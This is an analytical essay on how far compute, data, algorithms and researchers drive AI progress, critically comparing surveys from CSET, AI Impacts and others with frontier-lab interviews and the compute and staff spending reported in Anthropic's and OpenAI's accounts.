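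The comparison is also a poor guide to the very largest projects. The highest option CSET offered was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours". A training run of Chinchilla's size, which would take about 660,000 GPU-hours on H800s, falls in that category, and so would a run a hundred times larger. CSET also used a statistical test that compares the order of the answers rather than the amounts, so a few enormous industry projects would barely affect the result, even if they used more compute than all the others combined. Some of those projects may also be missing, since 18 per cent of industry researchers gave neither a cost nor a number of GPU-hours, twice the share of academics.

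Lee and colleagues' data show how uneven access can be. In 2021, 229 of their respondents estimated how many GPUs they could use, and 62 per cent had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 85.6 per cent of the roughly 11,200 GPUs that respondents reported. That is about 640 each for those fifteen and seven or eight each for everyone else. (Some people may share a cluster and have counted the same GPUs twice, so the total is not a count of physical chips.)

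Researchers at large companies tended to have more GPUs, but the number also varied most among them, and no difference between any two job groups was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that a few extreme cases account for most of industry's advantage. In a May 2023 CSET webinar, Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's 2023 report, asked whether people who worry about a "compute divide" mean that industry generally has more compute than academia, or that a handful of technology companies have far more than anyone else. Both surveys provide only weak evidence of the general divide, and neither can rule out the narrower one, which Lee and colleagues' figures support.

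CSET found that academics were significantly more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access over the previous two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing to AI in the next decade. According to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the CSET report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 35 per cent of academics named better computing resources as a significant reason to move to industry, while 70 per cent named better pay.

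### What academics had in 2024

Khandelwal and colleagues also ran a survey, more recent than CSET's but much smaller. For three weeks in April 2024, they recruited academics by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels that several universities share. Fifty researchers from 35 institutions responded, about 60 per cent of them doctoral students. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they asked which GPUs people had and how long they could use them, as well as how many.

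A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s, the newest data-centre GPUs at the time. At one extreme, a professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A Swiss respondent, by contrast, expected the country's universities to have 1,000 H100s between them before long, but Khandelwal and colleagues checked and found that the number was 10,000.

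Eighty-five per cent had no budget for renting more compute. Renting also costs more than buying for a group that would use the machines constantly. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of buying a machine with eight A100s at less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years would cost about $650,000.

Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Khandelwal and colleagues take this to mean that most academics are dissatisfied, although 3 is the middle of the scale. Some complaints had little to do with the number of chips. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. 41 per cent said their cluster could not spread a job over several machines, so a model had to fit on one.

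The developers of Pythia-1B trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. From their benchmark, Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days with the best combination of software techniques, so better-equipped academics could manage the run. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would still take 170 days. A run of Chinchilla's size would take nearly 19 years even on four H800s, which are much faster than A100s.

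Between 70 and 80 per cent of the academics surveyed used GPUs for tasks such as adapting existing models, running them or training small ones. Only 17 per cent reported pre-training language or vision models with fewer than a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues infer from the satisfaction scores that a majority would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. This is plausible, but people who respond to a survey about compute shared on social media are probably more interested in large experiments than most academics, and respondents were not asked whether they would rather have had more data or staff.

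The three surveys asked different questions of different people, so they do not show whether the shortage got worse between 2021 and 2024. The largest models did grow over that period. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it rose about nineteenfold between CSET's main fieldwork and April 2024. Four GPUs may have been enough for many useful projects at both dates, but by April 2024 they fell much further short of what training a frontier model required.

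### Why heavy users worry most

CSET found that the more GPU-hours respondents had used on their largest project, the more they worried that a compute shortage would limit their future contributions. Academics near the top of the range worried more than any other group. Heavy users had also more often changed their plans because they lacked compute, and CSET reports that they were more likely to make compute their first budget priority.

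Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers who like compute-intensive methods choose them and then run into the limits of their hardware, while others choose work that needs little compute and seldom notice a shortage. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita say they think academics without much compute have already adapted by finding subfields and projects that they can pursue without it. One respondent told CSET they would love more compute but were "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

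This explanation undermines the survey's main finding. Two academics could both tell CSET that they had not rejected a project for lack of compute in the past two years, which is the only period it asked about. One might work on mathematical theory and have no use for a cluster. The other might have wanted, before that period, to study how language models learn grammar during training, but moved to a topic that needs only a desktop computer because she could not afford to train the models. The survey would miss her decision, even though compute has shaped her whole career. Gelles and Kinoshita accept part of this point, since they say that more compute could still benefit the next set of researchers and make new problems solvable.

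Adaptation probably doesn't explain the whole ranking, though. Researchers also avoid topics for which they can't get data or find collaborators, yet they rejected more projects for those reasons than for lack of compute. Adaptation could have reversed the order only if it hides more of the compute shortage than of the shortages of data or collaborators. Nobody has measured whether it does, but it might, because researchers know how many GPUs they have before they start planning, while they may discover only later that a dataset is poor or a colleague is too busy.

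It is also possible that using a lot of compute causes the worry. Researchers who have seen a larger model do better have good reason to want an even larger one, and scaling laws imply that each further improvement of the same size takes more compute than the last. If so, researchers who now say they have enough compute might want more after using a lot of it. CSET surveyed people only once, so its data cannot separate this effect from self-selection. A better test would be to offer a large amount of compute to randomly chosen light users and see whether they changed what they studied.

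One result from Lee and colleagues fits the adaptation account. Researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments. They may have chosen work that suited their hardware, or their employers may have needed smaller models. Either way, the number of GPUs researchers have is a poor guide to whether they feel limited by compute.

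### Would more public compute help?

When CSET ran its survey, the US government was considering a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Its proposed cost was $2.25 billion. CSET concluded that compute is not an all-purpose way to promote AI progress and that policymakers should pair any investment in it with measures to develop talent. In a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Musser called for more places for skilled immigrants in the short term and better education in the longer term.

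CSET also warned that public compute could widen the gap it was meant to close, because heavy users were the most eager for more and might take most of what the government provided. The concern is reasonable, but it rests on who said they wanted more compute, which may not match who would use it. If light users have given up on projects that needed more compute, as the adaptation account suggests, their lack of interest today is weak evidence of what they would do with a cluster they could count on.

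CSET asked respondents which of five kinds of government help they would find useful, and 325 chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff. Compute came ahead of data even though data shortages had stopped more projects. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers like resources they can use for many purposes, which would also explain the preference for grants. A grant can pay for a student, a dataset or a GPU, so that preference fits almost any view about whether people, data or compute are scarcest.

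The strongest argument against CSET's conclusion is that the average researcher may be the wrong person to ask. Musser notes that about three quarters of the latest "notable" models with known training compute were language models, but that far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers worked on them. He infers that policy based on those models would neglect most of the field. But a government that wants independent scientists to study the most capable systems should care most about the few researchers who try to, and those are the ones who say they lack compute. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute currently limits progress towards more general models, but add that this affects only a small minority of researchers. That minority may have grown since 2022 if more people have moved into language modelling.

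*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues for helping this minority. It notes that Google spent less than $1,000 on compute for its first transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017, and almost $200 million on Gemini Ultra in 2023. Few academics can help build the most advanced systems at that price. Public money could do little about this, since NAIRR's whole proposed budget would have paid for about eleven training runs at Gemini Ultra's price. Much smaller sums could still let academics train models with several billion parameters and run the controlled experiments that companies have little reason to publish.

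How the government allocates time on the machines would matter as much as how many it buys. If it only lets researchers apply for time, experienced users will probably write the best applications, and CSET's fear may come true. It could instead reserve time for people who have never used a large cluster and pay engineers to help them move their work onto it. A few of CSET's respondents asked for technical staff because switching to an unfamiliar system takes skills that many research groups don't have.

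## How much do researchers think the field's progress owes to compute?

Researchers in CSET's 2022 survey gave compute more credit than any other factor for the field's progress over the past decade, but they expected better algorithms to matter most in the next. Even so, about half would have spent extra money for their own projects first on people, and only about a fifth on compute.

### Looking back and looking ahead

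CSET listed five factors and asked respondents how far they agreed that each had produced the progress of the past decade. It then asked the same about the next decade. Gelles and colleagues report the share who strongly agreed:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| More support for AI projects | 33% | 42% | +9 |
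| A larger number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

These percentages are shares of respondents, not shares of progress. Respondents rated each factor separately and could strongly agree about all five, which is why each column adds up to more than 200 per cent. A respondent might have strongly agreed about compute whether they thought it had produced a third of the decade's progress or nine tenths.

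Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Gelles and colleagues used a test designed for two separate groups, although the same people answered about both decades. Using that test on such data usually makes real changes harder to detect, so these two results are probably sound. A more suitable test might have shown that the nine-point rise for support was significant too.

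Compute drops from first place to fourth, but data, support and compute are only four points apart in the second column. With roughly 400 answers, each figure could easily be off by five points, so the order below algorithms means little. Two in five respondents still strongly agreed that compute would drive progress, and the fall includes anyone who moved from strong to milder agreement, so it doesn't mean that respondents expected compute to stop mattering.

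Researchers can credit compute with the field's progress and still want to spend their own money on people without contradicting themselves. Someone adapting a vision model trained by Google may need only a good doctoral student, yet know that much of the model's quality comes from the thousands of chips used to train it. Similarly, 90 per cent of respondents called skill very or extremely important to their best project, but only 32 per cent strongly agreed that having more researchers had driven the field's progress.

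Respondents may have expected more from algorithms because they thought compute was becoming too expensive, or because they had seen the diminishing returns in scaling laws. They may also have been optimistic about their own work, since many AI researchers build their careers on proposing new methods. The answers don't show which of these reasons mattered.

An older survey gives some reason to be wary of the forecast. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 what would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. According to Gelles and colleagues, some algorithmic approaches came first, followed by computing hardware and then data. When CSET's respondents later looked back on the decade that was then beginning, compute came first, data second and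 algorithms last.

Müller and Bostrom asked about a distant goal rather than the next ten years, and they surveyed different people, so this was not a failed forecast. But researchers may tend to expect the next advance to come from ideas and then credit the last one to hardware. People can estimate what a data centre will cost, but nobody knows the limits of an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Once everyone uses an algorithm, it is easy to forget that somebody had to invent it, and so to overlook its part in past progress.

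Gelles and colleagues also describe a survey, published in 2019 by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, in which experts considered what they could do with unlimited compute. Most predicted that progress would increase by 50 per cent or more. That range has no upper limit, so the result is consistent with both modest and very large expected gains. If most answers were near the bottom of the range, the experts thought unlimited compute would not even double the rate of progress. They answered no comparable question about unlimited data or talent, so the survey can't be used to rank the three inputs.

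Four years into the decade that CSET asked about, it is still unclear whether its respondents were right. Reasoning models depend on both new methods and more compute, so people on either side can cite them as evidence.

### Imagining a decade with less

Agreement with a statement is weak evidence of the size of an effect. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked researchers to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if less of one input had been available.

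AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports answers collected between 12 June and 3 August 2022, at about the same time as CSET's main fieldwork. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, and each person answered a random selection of the questions. The median answers about inputs were:

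| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Its cost fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training data | Half as much effort went into larger and more available datasets | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, for instance because insights came half as often | 50% |
| Funding | Universities and companies had half as much | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as much research effort, of the same quality | 25% |

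The medians add up to 220 per cent, so they can't be shares of progress either. The same lost progress can appear in several rows because the inputs overlap. Funding buys hardware and pays researchers, and researchers invent algorithms.

Hardware ranks first in this survey, as compute did in CSET's. Algorithms rank joint second, whereas respondents to CSET's survey, conducted at almost the same time, put them last. The two organisations surveyed different people, but how they worded the question may matter more. A researcher might think that halving algorithmic progress would have greatly slowed the field and still hesitate to agree strongly that the decade's progress was "the result" of algorithms. Together, the surveys support the view that researchers credited compute most, but they do not establish a firm ranking of the other inputs.

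(AI Impacts had run a nearly identical survey in 2016. Its 2022 results page sets many answers beside those from 2016, but not the ones about inputs.)

### What "half" means

The hypothetical changes in the five questions differ in size. If hardware cost $100 at the start of the period, a 20-fold fall brings the price to $5, while a 5-fold fall brings it to $20. Respondents to the hardware question therefore imagined chips four times as expensive as they really were, while respondents to the researcher question imagined half as many people.

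AI Impacts correctly described the smaller price fall as "around half as far on a log scale", since the logarithm of 5 is 54 per cent of the logarithm of 20. Halving on a log scale is sensible for a trend that grows or shrinks by a constant percentage each year. But it halves the change in price over the period, whereas the questions about researchers and funding halve the amount available.

The algorithm question also involves halving a change, possibly a much larger one than for hardware. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for recent years, they would become about 59,000 times as efficient over ten years. Half of that gain on a log scale is 243-fold, which would leave methods 243 times less efficient than with the full gain. "Half" thus means a factor of 2 for researchers, 4 for hardware and perhaps hundreds for algorithms. The data question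 could involve either kind of halving, since AI Impacts suggested that there might be half as many datasets, or that existing ones might be smaller or worse.

Respondents gave the lowest answers for researchers and funding, the two inputs whose amount they were asked to imagine halved. Their answers for the other three inputs were all 50 per cent or more. Much of the apparent ranking may therefore come from how the questions were worded.

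The hardware figure can be roughly corrected, because making chips four times as expensive is like twice halving the compute that a dollar buys. If both halvings reduce progress by the same number of percentage points, each reduces it by 30. If each instead removes the same share of the remaining progress, that share is about 37 per cent, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. Either figure is close to the 35 per cent for halving funding and not far above the 25 per cent for halving researchers. The correction narrows the gap between hardware and researchers from 35 points to between 5 and 12.

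### Could 60 per cent be right?

Even for a fourfold rise in price, 60 per cent looks high. Between 2010 and 2022, the training compute of leading systems doubled about every six months, or about 20 times in a decade. If developers had spent the same money on chips that ended up four times as expensive, they would have finished the decade with a quarter of the compute, or two doublings fewer. Assuming that progress depends only on training compute and that every doubling brings the same amount of it, they would have lost a tenth of the progress and been one year behind. At today's fivefold annual growth, they would be about ten months behind.

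This calculation holds spending fixed, but AI Impacts did not tell respondents to do so. A 20-fold fall in price accounts for only about four of the 20 doublings. Most of the others came from developers spending more, and they might have spent less if each dollar had bought less.

For example, a company that gets a promising result from a $500,000 training run may approve a $5 million run next. If chips cost more, the same $500,000 would train a smaller model or use less data, the result would be less impressive, and the company might wait. Over ten years, such decisions would add up. If spending had slowed in the same proportion as the fall in hardware prices, the field would have lost about nine of its 20 doublings, or 46 per cent of its progress on the same assumptions.

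That is much closer to 60 per cent. To lose the full 60 per cent, the field would have had to miss 12 doublings of compute, leaving it with about 4,000 times less. A fourfold difference in price seems too small to explain a gap that large. But more expensive chips would also have meant fewer experiments and probably slower progress in algorithms, which the calculation leaves out.

Spending could also have risen. Matching a rival's model would have cost a company four times as much in training, and some companies would have paid it. The answer therefore depends on how investors and managers behave, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

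The answer also depends on what counts as progress. Someone who judges AI by how useful it is may think that most of the decade's progress came in the last year or two. By that measure, a one-year delay would have removed far more than a tenth of it.

The median answer of 60 per cent is therefore a defensible guess at the total effect that more expensive hardware would have had, but a poor estimate of what developers would lose with a quarter of the compute and nothing else changed.

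### The later rounds

AI Impacts ran the survey again from 5 to 24 October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), but the survey covered authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents again estimated that a smaller fall in hardware cost would have had the largest effect on progress. They estimated the smallest effects for researcher effort and algorithmic progress. Respondents disagreed widely about every input, but overall they thought all five had contributed substantially.

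Algorithms had fallen from joint second place to the bottom, where CSET's respondents had also put them. Researchers may have given less credit to new ideas after watching language models improve so much with scale. The wider choice of venues is probably not the reason, since Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the 2025 journal version of the paper that authors from the new venues and the original two held similar opinions. But one such change between two rounds is weak evidence of a trend, because people tend to answer questions like these in round numbers, so a median can jump by ten points when only a few of them change their minds.

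Grace and colleagues argue that the fairly even spread across inputs "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. The spread does count against the strongest version of that view. If cheap hardware had produced nearly all the progress, respondents should have thought that losing half of the field's data or funding would have made little difference.

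The even spread may have other explanations. Inputs that work only in combination will all look important when someone takes one away. A developer short of either chips or data would make poor models, even with plenty of the other. Both inputs would therefore get high scores even if compute had grown a thousand times faster than data and accounted for most of the improvement over time. A respondent with no clear view might also assume that half the input brings half the progress, and two of the five medians in 2022 were exactly 50 per cent.

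Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. For every input, more people than they expected answered 0 per cent, meaning no difference, or 100 per cent, meaning no progress without it. Both answers are hard to defend for an input like research effort. A respondent might have written 100 to mean that progress would have taken 100 per cent longer, or that 100 per cent of it would still have happened. A few such mistakes would have little effect on the median, but a large number in the same direction would shift it.

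The respondents' experience is another limit. They had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, but the questions covered about a decade, so at least half of them were judging some of that period from what they had read or heard.

Wording also had a large effect elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this gap. Since such similar questions produced answers almost 70 years apart, a difference of ten or twenty points between inputs does not show much when respondents were asked to imagine losing such different amounts of each.

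In the journal version, Grace and colleagues left the input question out of the main results. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented.

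The results that Portfolio describes cover timelines, risks and the preferred pace of development, but not the inputs to progress. They do show how quickly opinion can change. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. Opinions about compute may have changed just as much since October 2023, before researchers had seen reasoning models.

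### Whether scaling is enough

In a more recent survey, run in 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can. The result is widely quoted and seems to show that researchers have lost confidence in compute.

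This result concerns whether scaling is sufficient to reach a particular goal, so it is only weak evidence of how much compute has contributed so far. A researcher could think that compute produced 90 per cent of the past decade's progress and still join the 76 per cent, because she thinks AGI requires systems that keep learning after their training ends and that simply making today's models larger won't produce them. Her colleague might credit algorithms with most of the progress so far but be in the minority because he believes the field now has all the ideas it needs.

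The question also covers more than compute. Developers who scale up current approaches usually add data too, so a respondent might doubt that scaling will work because good data is running out. A respondent might also think that scaling will fall short of AGI but still produce large improvements for many years. The AAAI result is therefore compatible with nearly any answer to the CSET and AI Impacts questions. It counts against the claim that more compute alone will produce general intelligence, but only as a report of what researchers believed in 2025.

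An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews covers the same issue but is much weaker evidence. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 103 researchers answered online. All had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including unreviewed preprints. Of the respondents, 52.4 per cent said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent said current methods were sufficient, and 26.2 per cent said they might be.

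Comparing Cybernews's 52 per cent with the AAAI's 76 per cent does not show that researchers have come round to scaling. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, a sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The questions also differ, since "current methods" could include better algorithms as well as larger models, and the methods in use changed between early 2025 and late 2026.

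Some answers in the same poll were inconsistent. Twenty-three respondents (22.3 per cent) said that AGI already existed, but only 20 said that current methods were sufficient to reach it. At least three people therefore said that AGI existed but did not say that current methods could produce it.

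## Do researchers at the frontier laboratories see it differently?

Few frontier researchers have given published interviews, but most of those who have expect compute to be the main constraint on progress. The AI companies with usable financial accounts spend more on compute than on everything else combined. In CSET's 2022 survey, however, shortages of data and people had stopped more projects than shortages of compute. Surveys of the field reach few people at the companies that train the most capable models, but this explains less of the difference than one might expect.

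### Who the surveys miss

For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published at one of six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio.hu, the survey's authors think it probably under-represents frontier companies because those companies publish less and less at such venues. An engineer who spent 2023 preparing a secret training run may have published nothing that year and so not been invited, even if she knew a lot about the value of compute.

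CSET's survey has the same weakness, since it also relied mainly on publications. Its 84 respondents from large companies can't be treated as a sample of frontier researchers, because those companies employ many people who work on AI but don't train frontier models.

### What frontier researchers say in interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, or 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate machines.

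The interviewees first reconsidered a project of their own that had taken at least a month. They estimated how long it would take in this scenario and what would stop it from going even faster. Most named the time needed to run experiments. They then estimated how quickly the field would make several years' worth of ordinary progress:

| Researcher | Ordinary progress | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
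|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Even the most optimistic researcher expected only a 20-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour. With the exponent of 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk gave labour, research output would rise about 230-fold. All five researchers evidently thought that something other than labour would soon limit the speed-up.

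The interviewees disagreed about how much clever researchers could achieve with the compute they had. One estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would bring a gain of 5 per cent, while another thought it would make them ten times as fast. The gain depends on how often small experiments predict what happens in large models. One interviewee pointed out that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. If many methods behave like this, even clever researchers will need large experiments to test them.

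These interviews are limited evidence about present shortages. The scenario assumes no shortage of labour, so people could be expected to name compute as the remaining obstacle. One researcher did say that a lack of compute already holds up experiments, citing a backlog of them waiting to run. But another said that fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model with a little more training, is held back more by a lack of talent than of compute. Forethought found all five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

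Researchers in a different set of interviews put more emphasis on people's time. Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All of them said coding and debugging were important and time-consuming, even for senior staff, while coming up with hypotheses seemed to take much less time. Compute came up mainly as a possible obstacle to AI agents running their own experiments.

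This does not contradict the Forethought interviews. Owen asked what researchers do and which tasks AI might take over, so the answers were bound to be about their work. A researcher can write code for her next experiment while the current one waits for GPUs, so she would describe a day full of engineering even if the wait limited how fast the project moved. Owen also interviewed people outside the frontier companies.

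Neither study included questions about how much slower the interviewees' work would go with a tenth of the compute, or with a tenth of the colleagues. Those questions would change each input by the same factor, unlike AI Impacts' questions about "half", and would concern work the respondents know well.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up

AI tools have already begun to add to the supply of research labour at Anthropic. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 the median Anthropic researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average answer for the later Claude Mythos Preview was four times. Yet Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in its researchers' productivity would less than double the overall rate of progress.

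Todd doubts the fourfold figure because the survey was informal and software engineers in an earlier study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He prefers an estimate of 1.6 times, which he thinks would speed up progress by about 1.2 times, since progress also needs other inputs, "especially compute". Both conversions from productivity to progress are judgments rather than measurements. Still, Anthropic's claim that a large gain in labour would bring a much smaller gain in progress deserves some weight, because the company has a commercial reason to make its tools sound transformative.

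### Compute and staff in the accounts

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, 58 per cent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Reuters drew on an early copy of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed in October 2026. A company must submit this document before selling shares to the American public.

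Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that compute also takes up more than half of spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax spent $180 million on compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $192 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on compute to serve users between August and December 2025, and $1 billion on staff. The $4 billion does not include research compute.

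These comparisons can understate the cost of staff, because frontier companies pay people partly in shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic had granted awards worth $26.8 billion that it had not yet recorded as expenses by June 2026. Most of this, $23.7 billion, is for shares that start to count as an expense only when the company goes public. Spread over 2.1 years, the average period Anthropic gives, the $23.7 billion would add about $11 billion a year to staff costs.

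Anthropic appears to spend heavily on both compute and people, but compute costs it far more. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and had about 5,300 employees at the end of that quarter, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, it spends about $7.5 million a year on compute for each employee. The share awards it has yet to expense come to about $5 million per employee.

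### How the laboratories divide their compute

Some of this compute serves customers, so total spending overstates what goes into making better models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, nearly three quarters of its total compute spending. The estimate is based on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled that figure to $2 billion.

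Final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D compute spending. The share for final runs would therefore be small even if the GPT-4.5 estimate were far too low. The reported spending totals are also uncertain, because they include projections for the last three months of the year.

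The other nine tenths went to experiments, but also to producing artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released. Even so, the split suggests that OpenAI thought it worth spending several times as much on finding out what to train as on the final training.

OpenAI's R&D compute kept growing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projection of about $9 billion for the year and concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Leaked financial accounts suggest a higher figure. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025 and $6.05 billion towards the cost of revenue, mainly serving customers. TechSpot puts OpenAI's total R&D budget at $19.18 billion, so more than half went to Microsoft.

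Judging by these payments, research took 64 per cent of the compute, whereas Epoch AI describes OpenAI's 2025 split between research and inference as roughly even. The payments cover only one supplier, and other suppliers may have handled more of the inference. By either estimate, inference took a larger share than the year before.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from at least 52 per cent a year earlier. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent. Anthropic runs all its work on shared compute and does not publish how it divides that compute between research and training, so the share used for final training runs is unknown.

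### What the spending shows

Anthropic said in its filing that customer demand exceeded the compute available. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue, but it still put about two thirds of its compute into research, training and internal use. Some of that compute may have been hard to sell, since research jobs can run at night when customers need less. But Anthropic almost certainly gave up revenue for research, and that is better evidence of what its managers believe than what they say in interviews.

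A laboratory can spend more on compute than on staff without thinking that compute matters more than people. A company that wants the most progress for its money will move spending from one input to another until the move no longer seems to help. At that point, an extra dollar should look about equally valuable in either use, however unequal the totals are. A laboratory that spends $4 on compute for every $1 on staff may therefore expect the same benefit from an extra dollar on either.

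The two kinds of spending are also becoming harder to tell apart. "Internal use" includes running Claude for Anthropic's own employees. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. When a researcher has Claude write a program she would once have asked a junior colleague to write, the company records the expense as compute, although it has bought engineering work.

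Managers can also be wrong about returns. Laboratories order much of their compute a year or more before they use it. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says that over one to two years "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*, 2026). Anthropic has nevertheless signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, by Mint's count. Its revenue has grown fast enough to make its earlier purchases look wise. That growth shows that customers want its models, but not how much worse the models would have been with half the research compute.

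Some of the money also comes from companies that gain when a laboratory buys more chips. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic and sell it compute, so they get part of their investment back as sales. This gives them a reason to fund more compute than the research alone would justify. Competition can have a similar effect, because a laboratory may buy compute partly to keep up with a rival.

### How both answers can be right

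Most researchers can be held back mainly by a shortage of talented people even while compute limits most of the field's progress. Imagine a field of 1,000 research teams. Fifty train the largest models, and all fifty say compute limits them most. Of the other 950, 190 say compute and 760 say people. A survey of every team would find that 24 per cent named compute.

If the survey missed 40 of the 50 frontier teams, the figure would be 21 per cent, so the gap in coverage hardly changes the result in this example. Counting every team equally has a much larger effect. Suppose the frontier teams produce 80 per cent of the gains in capability and the other teams produce equal shares of the rest. Teams that name compute would then account for 84 per cent of the gains, even though three quarters of all teams name people.

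The input that contributed most in the past may be the wrong one to buy next, as a second example shows. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points on a test each time it doubles either its compute or its research staff. If it doubles its compute five times and its staff once over five years, compute has produced 50 of the 60 points gained.

The laboratory now spends $800 million a year on compute and $100 million on staff, and it has another $100 million to spend. It could buy an eighth more compute, which would add 1.7 points, or double its staff at current pay, which would add 10. It should hire people, even though compute produced five sixths of its past progress.

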